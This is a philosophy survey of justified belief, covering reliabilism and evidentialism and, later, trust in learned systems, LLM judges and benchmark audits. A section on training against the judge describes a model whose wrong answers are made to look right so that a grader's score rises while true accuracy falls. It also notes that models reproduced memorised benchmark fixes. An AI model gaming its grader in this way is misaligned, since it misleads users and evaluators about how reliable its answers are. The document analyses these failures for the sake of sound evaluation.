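The distinction between justification and excuse makes it easier to accept that Radha's belief is unjustified. Calling it unjustified sounds like another accusation against her, but it need not be one if she has a complete excuse. An internalist could reply that the people who taught her are at fault, and that she responded sensibly to what they said. But then her belief would be justified, which sounds wrong.

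An externalist may be able to distinguish Radha from Vicki. Taking experience at face value is reliable in normal human surroundings, though not in the vat. Believing what a community says about which wives deserve beating is unreliable even in normal surroundings. Sosa's theory can therefore give the popular verdict on both women. If this explanation is right, Radha's case supports requiring reliability in normal conditions, but it doesn't support a reliabilist who denies that Vicki is justified.

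The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that ideology fully explains the verdict on Nour. In his variant, the host is not racist but has Asperger's, which shows only in subtle behaviour. If a guest who picks up on this also seems justified, the racism does not make the difference. Reading other people from cues one cannot name is an ordinary skill, and readers may assume that Nour has a long record of success with it, which Norman lacks. On that assumption, Nour resembles the horse buyer, whose case is less clear than Norman's.

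Johnson King (2022), in *Radical internalism*, agrees with Srinivasan that pernicious ideology distorts people's evidence and how they form beliefs, but denies that this makes externalism the better theory. Pettigrew (2021), in *Radical epistemology, structural explanations, and epistemic weaponry*, distinguishes arguments that rest on intuitions about cases from arguments about the practical, moral and political uses of a concept of justification. He finds an argument of the political kind in Srinivasan's work and opposes it. The distinction is useful because a concept of justification might help people criticise an oppressive society without being the concept that knowledge requires.

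### The same evidence under different norms

Goldman offered another way to be fair to badly taught people in "Epistemic Relativism and Reasonable Disagreement" (in Feldman and Warfield's collection *Disagreement*, 2010). He assumed that one system of norms for belief is objectively right for everyone. A person is then justified in an attitude if and only if it conforms to what that system prescribes, given her total evidence. But people can have different evidence about which system is right.

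Feldman had argued that two people who have shared all their evidence cannot reasonably disagree, because a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude to any proposition. Goldman's first answer was that the right norms may permit more than one. In 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called its projections "likely", meaning 66 to 90 per cent. If a norm is that loose, a person who is 70 per cent confident and one who is 85 per cent confident can both comply with it.

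His main answer concerns Amanda and Jerome, who have the same evidence about a question but different evidence about norms. He left the question open, so suppose it is whether a new remedy works. Half of all patients recover without treatment, and 9 of the 12 who took the remedy (75 per cent) recovered. Amanda's teachers, whom she has every reason to trust, taught her to believe in a remedy if at least 70 per cent of patients recover. Jerome's teachers, equally trustworthy as far as he can tell, taught him to believe in one only if a useless remedy would do at least as well less than 5 per cent of the time. Here a useless remedy would do so about 7.3 per cent of the time (299/4,096). Amanda therefore believes that the remedy works, and Jerome suspends judgement.

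If the right system prescribes suspending judgement, Jerome's attitude is justified and Amanda's is not. But Amanda is still justified in believing that her attitude is justified, because she has good testimony for her norm and has applied the norm correctly. Goldman called this second-order justification and argued that it makes her more reasonable, and sometimes outweighs the lack of first-order justification. Amanda and Jerome can therefore disagree reasonably, even though at least one of them has an unjustified attitude.

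Goldman had already accepted in 1980 that someone could be justified in thinking that an unjustified belief was justified. His new claim is that this status is worth having. He asked at which point anyone could fault Amanda: when she adopted her norm, when she applied it, or when she formed her belief. If "non-culpable" seems faint praise, he added, we can say she behaved properly throughout. This change of wording helps less than he hoped, because a traveller who follows a signpost that vandals have turned the wrong way also behaves properly at each step, and Williamson would say she has an excellent excuse for being in the wrong town.

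Goldman's status differs from a mere excuse because a person has it only if she responds correctly to evidence about norms. The physician probably has it, since her teachers told her to trust the textbook and almost every epistemologist accepts some norm that permits people to trust what others tell them. Jennifer Lackey and Baron Reed objected that unreliable teachers can't justify their pupils in accepting a norm. Goldman replied that such teachers may still be reliable on most everyday matters. The physician's teachers might have been right about broken bones and the location of the dissecting room, and wrong only about fevers.

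People can also have misleading evidence about very basic norms. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, and many people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She cannot be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the researchers presented an argument for each answer, 65 per cent of subjects found the one based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist bank teller more convincing. Goldman suggested that if intuitions justify beliefs until something defeats them, people who have never studied probability may be justified in accepting a bad norm here. Stich's gambler might likewise be justified in accepting his rule, and a reliabilist could say so without calling the rule good.

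Goldman saw that his proposal might start a regress. If second-order justification can outweigh first-order justification, perhaps third-order justification outweighs both, and so on. He answered that evidence soon runs out at higher levels. The physician has some evidence that her methods are good, but little or none about whether she is justified in thinking that she is justified in using them. She should suspend judgement about that, and doing so doesn't outweigh her justification at the lower levels.

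Little relativism remains in Goldman's view. Unlike a thoroughgoing relativist, he didn't deny that some systems of norms are more correct than their rivals. Only the evidence about which system is correct varies between communities. He accepted that people with exactly the same evidence, including evidence about norms, can't reasonably disagree, except where loose norms allow leeway. So the disagreement between Amanda and Jerome may not last. Once Amanda hears how often a useless remedy would do as well as theirs, she has a reason to doubt her norm.

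The proposal works less well for Vicki than for the physician. If the right norms are those that lead to truth in the believer's own world, Vicki lacks second-order justification as well, because all her evidence for trusting her eyes comes from the computer. To give her second-order justification, Goldman would have to make the right norms the same in every world and explain what makes them right in worlds where they don't lead to truth.

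### Joining reliability with evidence

The cases of Vicki and Norman suggest a theory that requires both a reliable process and evidence. This theory would explain why Norman's belief is unjustified, since he apparently has no evidence even though his process is reliable. But it can't explain why Vicki's belief is justified. She has plenty of evidence but no reliable process, and adding an evidence requirement doesn't remove the reliability requirement she fails.

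Comesaña proposed a theory of this kind, on which a justified belief must come from a reliable process that is based on some evidence the believer has. Norman's belief just pops into his head and isn't based on evidence, so it isn't justified. To handle Vicki's case, Comesaña relies on his separate view that "justified" can refer to reliability in the speaker's world.

Beddor's main objection is that Norman could easily have evidence. Suppose his ears ring in a special way when, and only when, his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. He now bases his belief on an experience, but still has no idea that the ringing means anything. Comesaña could answer that the ringing doesn't *support* the belief. But if support depends on how probable the evidence makes the belief, the ringing supports it very well, since it occurs only when the President is in New York.

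The same difficulty arises for a trainee doctor whose patient has symptoms that only one disease can cause. The symptoms make the disease certain, but they don't justify the trainee in believing that the patient has it, because he has never studied them. Because of such cases, Comesaña now explains support by a kind of probability that he does not reduce to frequencies of truth. This gives better verdicts but abandons Goldman's aim of explaining justification without epistemic terms.

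Goldman argued for the combination in 2011 on the ground that evidentialists need reliability to explain what evidence is. If they define evidence as whatever justifies a belief, they explain justification by itself. If they define it as whatever a person knows, the account is still circular, because they explain knowledge in terms of justification. Goldman thought the best remaining answer was that evidence is a reliable sign of truth.

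Evidentialists also need to say when a belief fits the evidence. Maurice looks at a table and believes that it is a table and that it is twelve years old. Nothing in its appearance indicates its age, so only his first belief fits his experience. Other cases are less clear. Evidentialists say that training explains why an expert birdwatcher, but not a novice, is justified in identifying a woodpecker. Goldman replied that training matters because it makes the expert's judgements consistently true. Feldman and Conee can point out that what she has learned is in her mind, but that doesn't explain why it makes her belief fit the evidence.

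In *Goldman on Evidence and Reliability*, Lyons says Goldman's combined theory requires a reliable process that takes the evidence as input, and evidence that objectively supports the belief. Suppose Shirley and Madeleine believe the same well-supported hypothesis on the same evidence. Only Madeleine's belief is justified, because she is skilled at judging how far evidence supports a hypothesis, while Shirley guesses. For Vicki, Goldman could rely on his suggestion that the actual world fixes which experiences support which beliefs.

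Lyons agrees that some beliefs need evidence, but argues that only other beliefs can provide it. He adapts Keith Lehrer's story of Truetemp, a man who doesn't know that a surgeon has put an accurate thermometer in his brain. In Lyons's version, Truetemp hears a tone whose pitch varies with the temperature, and the tone leads him to accurate beliefs about the temperature. These beliefs seem as unjustified as they would be without the tone. They would be justified if he had good reason to believe that the pitch indicated the temperature.

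Another of Lyons's examples concerns Sacagawea, who joined the Lewis and Clark expedition in November 1804 and had a six-month-old baby in August 1805. Most people could work out that the baby was born in about February, so she was pregnant when she joined. Lyons imagines that, after secret brain surgery, Sarah reaches the same conclusion from the same two facts by the same steps, but unconsciously and with no beliefs about when the baby was born or how long a pregnancy lasts. Her process is as reliable as ours, yet her belief seems unjustified. Lyons infers that to be justified, she needs the intermediate beliefs we have.

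On Lyons's view, ordinary perceptual beliefs don't need support from other beliefs, but they must come from a reliable process, so Vicki's are unjustified. Norman's belief is unjustified because it needs support from other beliefs and has none. The main difficulty is saying which beliefs need support. Lyons's answer depends on how the believer's faculties developed, and Beddor tests it with the case of Noramoon. She belongs to a species that evolved clairvoyance, but she was born without it and acquired it from radioactive waste an hour after her birth. Lyons has to say that her clairvoyant beliefs are unjustified, but that the same beliefs are justified for her cousin, who was born with the power. Beddor is inclined to think that both cousins' beliefs are justified.

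In his January 2026 book, Beddor proposes to explain evidence in terms of reliability. On his view, a person has a reason to believe something if a reliable process available to her would lead from her present state to that belief. A belief is justified if it is based on such a reason and nothing ultimately defeats the reason. Defeaters are themselves reasons to think either that the belief is false or that its grounds don't indicate the truth.

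Beddor uses a method from Pollock to decide which reasons survive. Every reason is "in" at level 0. At each later level, a reason is in unless a reason that was in at the previous level defeats it. This method easily handles the case in which Jones finds his parents' letter admitting their hoax, which was a problem for Goldman's 1979 condition.

| Level | Jones's memories | His parents' story | The letter |
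|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In | In | In |
| 1 | Out | Out | In |
| 2 and above | In | Out | In |

The memories stay in from level 2 onwards, so Jones is justified in trusting them again.

On this theory, Norman has a reason for his belief, but Beddor agrees with Goldman that Norman also has a defeater. A reliable process would take him from the lack of any sign that he is clairvoyant to the conclusion that he probably is not. A baby with Norman's power would not yet have this defeater, and Beddor is inclined to call the baby's clairvoyant beliefs justified.

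Beddor adds evidence to reliabilism, but his theory doesn't settle whether Vicki's experience of a tree gives her a reason to believe there is one. It does if we measure reliability in normal conditions, but not if we measure it in her world. Beddor treats the choice of where to measure reliability as a separate problem, so the main difficulty with reliabilism remains.

He also sketches a theory for degrees of confidence, which can be more or less accurate instead of true or false. A common measure penalizes a degree of confidence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. If the physician is 90 per cent confident that each patient will recover, and two in ten do, her average penalty is 0.65 (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81). It would be 0.16 at 20 per cent confidence and 0.25 at 50 per cent.

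R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew show that, on certain assumptions about how accuracy is scored, any plan for revising one's confidence that departs from the standard rule of probability is less accurate than some plan that follows it. Beddor uses this result to explain why ignoring evidence is a mistake by reliabilist standards. But hardly anyone follows the rule exactly, and a process can be reliable enough without being the best. Beddor therefore suggests that an attitude may be justified only if the person used the most reliable process available to her.

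This brings the best available standards back into reliabilism as a requirement, where the best standards are the most reliable ones. Without a tally, the physician could not have arrived at 20 per cent, but she might have arrived at 50 per cent by treating every remedy as an even bet until somebody had counted the cures, if that policy was available to someone with her training.

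## When a person may believe what a learned system says (2018 to 2026)

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. If a physician today uses one to read chest X-rays, its developers may be able to tell her how often it was right about thousands of earlier images. Her eighteenth-century predecessor lacked such a tally but could follow the argument of a textbook, whereas she can't follow how the program reached its result for her patient.

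Suppose a program classifies an X-ray as showing pneumonia, and a user comes to believe that the patient has it. The question is whether the user's belief is justified. That doesn't depend on whether the program has beliefs of its own, since people can form justified beliefs by reading a thermometer, which has none.

### Too many steps to check

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) turned to reliabilism because nobody can check every step of a large computer simulation. They started from Paul Humphreys's notion of epistemic opacity, in which a process is opaque to a person if she does not know all the steps that bear on whether to believe its result. The computer may discard the steps as it goes, or there may be too many for her to survey. Someone who knows how the processor works may be able to follow every step of a program that only displays a greeting, but nobody can do so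 for a simulation with a billion steps, since checking one step a second without a break would take about 32 years.

Julian Newman argued that opacity is a symptom of bad engineering, because a well-designed program consists of parts that people can check. Durán and Formanek replied that good engineering also hides details, since programmers use ready-made parts to avoid thinking about what is inside them. Newman's argument is even weaker against a trained network, because no engineer divided its calculations into meaningful parts.

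If people had to survey a computation before they could justifiably believe its result, they would have to give up much of modern science. Durán and Formanek rejected the requirement and adapted Goldman's 1979 theory. According to their *computational reliabilism*, a belief about the results of a simulation is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. They named four sources of reliability:

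- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree;
- the past successes and failures of the techniques involved;
- expert knowledge.

As an example of robustness analysis, they described two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy by Marco Ajelli and colleagues. The two agreed closely on when infections would peak, although the one with less detail about people's contacts infected 5 to 10 per cent more of the population. This agreement is some reason to think the timing was not a quirk of either model.

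According to Durán and Formanek, a researcher can justifiably believe the result of a reliable simulation without proving that the simulation is reliable. But if she claims that a verification procedure is reliable, she must give reasons for trusting it, a demand that Goldman had avoided. They thought this reflected how scientists work, and admitted that they could not say where the chain of reasons ends.

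### Computational reliabilism in 2025

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extended the theory to algorithms in general. On his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time and has been specified, coded and maintained using "reliability indicators". The rival view, transparency, requires someone to show how the algorithm arrived at the output.

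*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) described computational reliabilism as frequentist, meaning it measures reliability by how often a process has been right. Durán now prefers propensity, or how often the process would be right over an appropriate range of cases. Suppose a program has read 1,000 X-rays from one scanner and got 950 right, but would get only 600 in 1,000 right with scanners at other hospitals. Its record is 95 per cent, but its propensity is lower if the appropriate range includes those hospitals. Durán presents this as a departure from Goldman, but the difference is small, since Goldman wrote of a process's tendency in 1979 and by 1988 had begun to count results in nearby possible worlds.

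Durán divides the indicators into three types. Technical performance includes accuracy, the handling of errors and the quality of the data. Scientific practice covers how well the system incorporates the concepts, theories and expertise of its field. The social construction of reliability is the debate, replication and testing through which communities accept or reject a system and its outputs. No indicator guarantees reliability, and its weight can change with the setting. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' best judgement. (That is a measure of agreement, and it shows unreliability only if the clinicians were right.)

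### Pneumonia and asthma

One of Durán's medical examples is a neural network, discussed by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicts the risk to patients with pneumonia. It rated patients who also had asthma as low-risk, the opposite of what a doctor would expect. This was probably because hospitals had treated these patients more intensively, which had kept them alive.

The network does well on technical performance because its predictions match what happened to patients. Durán thinks it also does well on scientific practice and has problems only at the social stage. Physicians assume that a risk score compares patients who receive the same care, so they regard the system as unreliable.

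Locating the fault in the scientific practice seems more natural. The physicians wanted to know how dangerous pneumonia is for a patient, but the network predicted how patients fare after hospitals have responded to that danger. Durán's later work with two colleagues includes choosing a suitable target under scientific practice, and the network would fail that requirement.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 in 100 asthmatic patients die with the usual intensive treatment, and that 20 in 100 would die if the hospital sent them home. A physician who takes "low risk" to mean "likely to survive with the usual treatment" will be right about 95 in 100 of these patients. If she takes it to mean "safe to send home", she will be badly wrong about the whole group. The algorithm's output is the same in both cases, but only the first way of forming a belief from it is reliable. The algorithm's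 score therefore doesn't measure the reliability of the whole process that produces her belief, because that process includes how she interprets the output.

### What the indicators contribute

Durán describes the indicators as "reliability-conferring" and as part of our best efforts to make algorithms reliable, but only some of them help make a system reliable. A microscope works because its makers applied the laws of optics, and a learned system may improve because its developers removed mislabelled images from the training data. A validation test only measures how good the finished system is, and any errors in the answer key distort the measurement. Expert acceptance improves the system only if the experts' criticism leads someone to change it.

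This raises the old question about the textbook in a new form. Suppose a system for reading X-rays scored 95 per cent in its validation tests, radiologists approved its design, and independent teams replicated the results. But all the test images came from a few similar scanners, and at the physician's hospital the system is right 55 per cent of the time. Nobody has had a chance to notice. Is the physician justified in believing its output?

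If good indicators themselves justify an output, her belief is justified. But then computational reliabilism is no longer a form of reliabilism. It is the view that following the best available standards justifies a belief, with validation reports in place of the textbook. If the indicators are only evidence that the system is reliable, that evidence is misleading and her belief is unjustified. She may still have Goldman's weak justification, or an excuse, and she may be justified in thinking that her belief is justified. Durán's definition, read literally, requires both a reliable algorithm and the use of indicators, so it also counts her belief as unjustified.

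| Case | If indicators justify | If indicators are only evidence | If both are required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good indicators, reliable system | Justified | Justified | Justified |
| Good indicators, unreliable system | Justified | Unjustified | Unjustified |
| No indicators, reliable system | Unjustified | Justified, unless defeated | Unjustified |

The last one resembles the horse buyer's case. Someone who wants to treat the indicators as necessary can compare them with Goldman's 1988 requirement that a person acquire a method in a suitable way.

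A reliabilist could try to defend the physician's belief by describing her process more broadly, as believing the outputs of systems with good indicators. Suppose 80 of every 100 systems are reliable, with 95 per cent of their outputs true, and all 80 pass the checks. The other 20 are right half the time, and 5 of them also pass. A person who relies equally often on each of the 85 systems that pass will be right about 92 per cent of the time, so the physician's belief might be justified even when she is using one of the five unreliable ones. Whether this broad description is the right one is the generality problem again. Even this defence depends on how well the checks pick out reliable systems, not on whether they are the best checks anyone has.

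The evidential reading fits medical practice better. A hospital that has seen excellent validation results still has a reason to keep counting errors, because the results may not hold at that hospital. If the indicators were enough to justify the outputs, it would be hard to explain what the hospital was trying to find out by counting errors.

### A classifier of faces

Durán insists that accuracy is not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. Its area under the curve was 0.954, which is the probability that a randomly chosen criminal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal. Durán misreads this as meaning that the network classified about 95 per cent of the photographs correctly. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell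 to 48 per cent, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the photographs.

Durán argues that nobody could justifiably believe on this basis that a person is a criminal, however accurate the network was, because the network has no connection with what researchers know about crime. This goes beyond reliabilism, since Goldman's theory would count beliefs formed in this way as justified if they were true most of the time, unless something defeated them.

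A reliabilist can reject the network on grounds of reliability alone. About 40 per cent of the photographs showed criminals, a far higher proportion than in most places where anyone would use the network. Suppose it correctly classifies 95 per cent of criminals and 95 per cent of everyone else, and one person in 100 is a criminal. Among 10,000 people it will flag 95 criminals and 495 others, so about 84 per cent of the beliefs that a flagged person is a criminal will be false. The lack of scientific support still matters because it gives us reason to suspect that a good test result may not carry over to other people and other photographs.

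### Accurate but fragile

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, accepts that people can be justified in believing a reliable system's outputs, but argues that they may still not know that those outputs are true. His main example comes from work by DeGrave and colleagues on detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The images of patients with and without Covid came from different collections, and a system trained on them learned to tell the collections apart, partly by the space above the patients' shoulders. Vandenburgh imagines a version that is still highly accurate in use. A physician who relied on it would usually be right, but partly because of how her patients were positioned.

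He explains what is missing with a condition called safety, which a belief meets if it is true in all similar situations in which the person would hold it. If a healthy patient in the same position could easily have received the same result, the physician's belief is unsafe even when it is true. DeGrave and colleagues tested something close to this by combining images of healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients' X-rays, and the system did worse on the combined images.

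Safety can also depend on which diseases a hospital's patients have. A system that mistakes SARS for Covid may do no harm where nobody has SARS. But in a hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct diagnosis of Covid is unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same result.

Using an irrelevant feature does not always make a system unsafe. In Vandenburgh's example, *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, and a system must determine *x*. It calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers 1 if *z* is greater than 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When *x* is 1, *z* is either 1 or 1.3, and when *x* is 0, *z* is 0, so the system is always right even though *y* affects its calculation. Similarly, if software highlights the space above a patient's shoulders, the physician has a reason to investigate, but the highlighting doesn't prove that the diagnosis is unsafe.

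Some reliabilists reply that an irrelevant feature matters only if it makes the system less reliable in practice. Durán's appeal to propensity gives them a better reply, which is that a system that fails when patients stand differently is not reliable over an appropriate range of cases, even if its record so far is good. This answers much of the objection but not all of it, because a system can be right in nearly all of those cases and still be unsafe for a patient who resembles the exceptions. Reliabilists can accept this result, as they do in Gettier's cases.

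Vandenburgh also argues that people should not trust a system unless they are in a position to know that its outputs are true. He relies on Williamson's primary norm for belief, which a reliabilist can reject. The disagreement may make little difference to treatment. A physician who doesn't know that her patient has Covid can still isolate him because he probably has it.

### Reasons of one's own

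*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) raises an internalist objection to relying on language models, which are learned systems that produce text. Hila's highest standard is reflective knowledge, which requires access to the reasons for a belief. Someone who understands the proof that transfinite numbers exist meets this standard, but someone who accepts the result because mathematicians do is relying on a trustworthy source. A language model may transmit the result reliably, but Hila argues that it has no access to the reasons, and a user who copies its answer does not acquire them. If enough people stop working things out, fewer will be able to find errors or add to what the models transmit.

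The objection combines a claim about the model with a claim about its user. Hila allows that models have something like Sosa's animal knowledge. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies them even that, arguing that they have no internal mechanisms for forming, holding or revising beliefs. It adds that fluent text is becoming easier to obtain than justified belief. Neither view of the models settles whether a user's belief is justified, since a person can know the temperature from a thermometer that has no beliefs.

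When discussing users, Hila concedes a good deal to reliabilism. Nobody can work through the reasons for everything, and commuters cross bridges without checking the engineers' equations. When people lack reasons of their own, Hila asks them to evaluate their sources. A user who has found that a model answered 970 of 1,000 similar questions correctly has evaluated the source and has an ordinary inductive reason to believe the next answer. Vandenburgh likewise notes that evidentialists can treat the output of an accurate system as evidence. The user may still not understand why the answer is true, which is a serious loss for a student or a researcher, but a belief can be justified without that understanding.

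The reply is weaker for people who haven't kept track of how often the system is right. Suppose a model is right 98 per cent of the time about common medicines and 60 per cent of the time about rare combinations of them, and answers both kinds of question equally fluently. A user who asks about a rare combination can't tell from the answer that the model is less reliable on such questions. An internalist can say that she has no good reason to trust it, and a reliabilist who considers only questions about rare combinations will also call her belief unjustified. They would disagree about her beliefs about common medicines, which are usually right though she has no more reason to think so.

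### Physicians and systems together

A physician may also examine the X-ray herself and compare her judgement with the system's. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat the physician and the system as a single process. They define a third party, such as the patient, as justified in believing the joint prediction if and only if a reliable interaction between physician and system produced it. They propose *complementarity* as one indicator of technical performance. A person and a system achieve it when they make smaller errors together than either would alone.

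Some invented error rates show how complementarity differs from reliability. The last column takes 90 per cent as reliable enough.

| Hospital | Physician alone | System alone | Together | Complementarity? | Reliable together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 10% | 7% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 50% | 45% | 40% | Yes | No |
| C | 10% | 1% | 2% | No | Yes |

Ferrario and colleagues therefore call complementarity "evidential rather than constitutive". It is evidence that an interaction is reliable, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability, so it can't justify the patients at hospital B in believing what they hear. This answers the question that Durán's earlier wording left open, at least for this indicator.

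Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in which people working with AI systems did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. The results were worse for prediction tasks, such as diagnosis, than for creative ones. A patient therefore shouldn't assume that a diagnosis is more reliable because a physician and a system both contributed to it. Even when the two do better together on average, they can do worse for some groups of patients.

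At hospital A, the joint error rate is 7 per cent and the better of the two has an error rate of 10 per cent alone, so the gain is 3 percentage points. Ferrario and colleagues subtract from this gain the resources the interaction uses, such as the physician's extra time, converted into the same units at a rate the institution chooses. This may help the hospital decide whether the arrangement is worthwhile. But six extra minutes of a physician's time do not make the diagnosis less likely to be true, so it is hard to see why they should affect the patient's justification.

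Another example from Ferrario and colleagues shows how easily the two views of justification can be confused. Jack uses a free language model for his mathematics homework. Nobody has properly tested it on such problems, but he checks its work against his textbook, and he and the model often correct each other's mistakes. Lloyd, who forgot to do his homework, asks Jack for the answers. Ferrario and colleagues hold that Lloyd has reasons to accept them, because Jack's past work with the model shows stable complementarity. But if Lloyd has never seen that work, the answers may come from a reliable source without his having any reason to think so.

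## Grading outputs by truth and by the grader's standards (2023 to 2026)

Someone who trusts a model because it answered 970 of 1,000 similar questions correctly is also trusting the grader, which may be an answer key, a test program, a human expert or another model. Any of these can be wrong, and they don't all measure the same thing.

Suppose someone asks a language model to simplify 16/64, and it answers 1/4, explaining that the 6 on the top cancels the 6 on the bottom. The answer is true, but the explanation is wrong because the 6s are digits, not factors. The trick works for four of the 360 proper fractions that have two non-zero digits on the top and two on the bottom, with the last digit on the top matching the first on the bottom.

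| What a grade can measure | This answer |
|---|---|
| Whether this one answer is true | Pass |
| How often answers reached in this way are true | Fail (about 1%) |
| Whether the answer satisfies a rubric, such as "gives a fraction in lowest terms and shows the working" | Pass |
| Whether the stated steps are sound | Fail |

Process reliabilism is about how often such answers are true. One true answer is little evidence of that, just as one recovered patient doesn't show that the physician's powder works. A rubric expresses the grader's standards, but the best-standards view is about the best standards anyone could use. This rubric plainly doesn't contain them, since a better one would require the grader to check the working. A grade for soundness measures whether the stated reasons support the answer, which is closest to what evidentialists care about.

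The figure of 1 per cent applies only if the model actually cancelled the digits. It might instead simplify fractions by another method, which is correct 98 times in 100, and describe that method badly. The reliability of "such answers" therefore depends on the method that produced them, which the explanation may not show.

### Correcting a judge's score

Experts are expensive, so developers often have one language model mark another's answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them correct, and the judge accepts 95 per cent of the correct answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts 760 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, so the model scores 82 per cent.

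In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recover the true figure with Rogan and Gladen's 1978 formula. The formula uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and its specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects, here 70 per cent).

True accuracy = (score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this gives (0.82 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1), or 0.52/0.65, which is 0.80.

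A judge with these error rates overrates models whose true accuracy is below about 86 per cent and underrates those above it. A model that was right 95 per cent of the time would score only about 92 per cent.

Estimating the judge's error rates requires experts to mark a sample of answers that the judge has also marked. If the sample contains 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, a simple version of the correction by Lee and colleagues removes the bias, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true accuracy still runs from about 73 to 87 per cent.

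The judge's standards can therefore be quite poor and still provide good evidence about truth, as long as somebody has compared its verdicts with something better, in this case human judgement. Lee and colleagues define true accuracy by what human evaluators would say, and assume that the evaluators agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. If the evaluators share a mistake, the formula's estimate of accuracy will reflect it.

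### Training against the judge

Now suppose the developer trains the model to win the judge's approval, and afterwards only 700 of its 1,000 answers are correct. The judge still accepts 95 per cent of the correct answers, but it also accepts 80 per cent of the wrong ones, because the model has become so good at making them look right.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 700 |
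| Correct answers accepted | 760 | 665 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 240 |
| Judge's score | 82% | 90.5% |
| Score corrected with the old error rates | 80% | 93% |
| Score corrected with the current error rates | 80% | 70% |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 93% | 73% |

The judge's score rises by more than eight points while the true accuracy falls by ten. The old correction makes matters worse, because it still assumes that the judge rejects 70 per cent of wrong answers. The last row matters most for someone who sees only the accepted answers and believes them. She used to be wrong about one time in 14 and is now wrong more than one time in four.

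Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the proportion of correct answers changes, as long as the judge treats correct and wrong answers as it did before. Training against the judge breaks that condition.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies a similar failure, in which one set of error rates is used for two different models. He measures a judge's quality by J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that tosses a coin. In the example, J falls from 0.65 to 0.15. Dividing by such a small J magnifies every error in the estimated rates. Even if the developer pays experts to mark another 100 correct and 100 wrong answers after the training, the interval around the new figure of 70 per cent runs from about 42 to 98 per cent.

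Fiedler tested two real judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, by having them mark two smaller models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a standard set of test questions with an answer key.

| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma 3's answers | J for Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
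| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Mistral Large graded Gemma 3's biology answers so inaccurately that Fiedler could not rule out a J of zero, but it was noticeably better at grading Qwen 2.5's biology answers. Applying the same correction to both models can therefore reverse their ranking, and in one of his cases it put the wrong model ahead with confidence. In mathematics, Mistral Large's raw marks also reversed the ranking, putting the two models 4.6 percentage points apart when their true accuracies differed by 0.3.

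Fiedler concludes that anyone using a judge to compare models should first check the judge's J separately for each model. This requires expert labels for each model, which are much of the cost the judge was meant to save.

The training in the example improved the model according to the judge's standards. A defender of the best-standards view can reply that those standards were no longer the best available, since the developer could have bought new expert labels. That seems right, but it makes the best standards depend on a check against truth, or against the nearest thing to truth that anyone can afford.

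### Faulty keys and faulty tests

Grading with an answer key or a test program avoids some of these problems because a plausible explanation can't change the result. But people write the keys and tests, and three recent audits found many more mistakes in them than benchmark users had assumed.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and a program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

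The most common flaw, in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was a test that required some detail a correct solution need not have. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name the description didn't mention, so a programmer could fix the fault correctly and still fail by naming the function something else. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. One description covered only one of the three faults its tests checked.

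The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to problems that o3 tended to fail, so it can't be the rate for the whole benchmark. If all the other problems are sound, 82 of the 500 are faulty, or 16.4 per cent. A model that failed those 82 could score no more than 83.6 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9. Selecting problems that o3 tended to fail also made overly lax tests hard to find, because models will tend to pass a test that accepts wrong solutions.

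Some models passed tests that should have been nearly impossible for them, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description didn't mention, but the model's reasoning cited release notes for the software that did. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems, so their training data evidently included them. Remembering a published fix is a very reliable way to repair code whose fix is public, but it is useless for code that nobody has repaired yet. Most people who consult a score want to know how well a model repairs code of the second kind.

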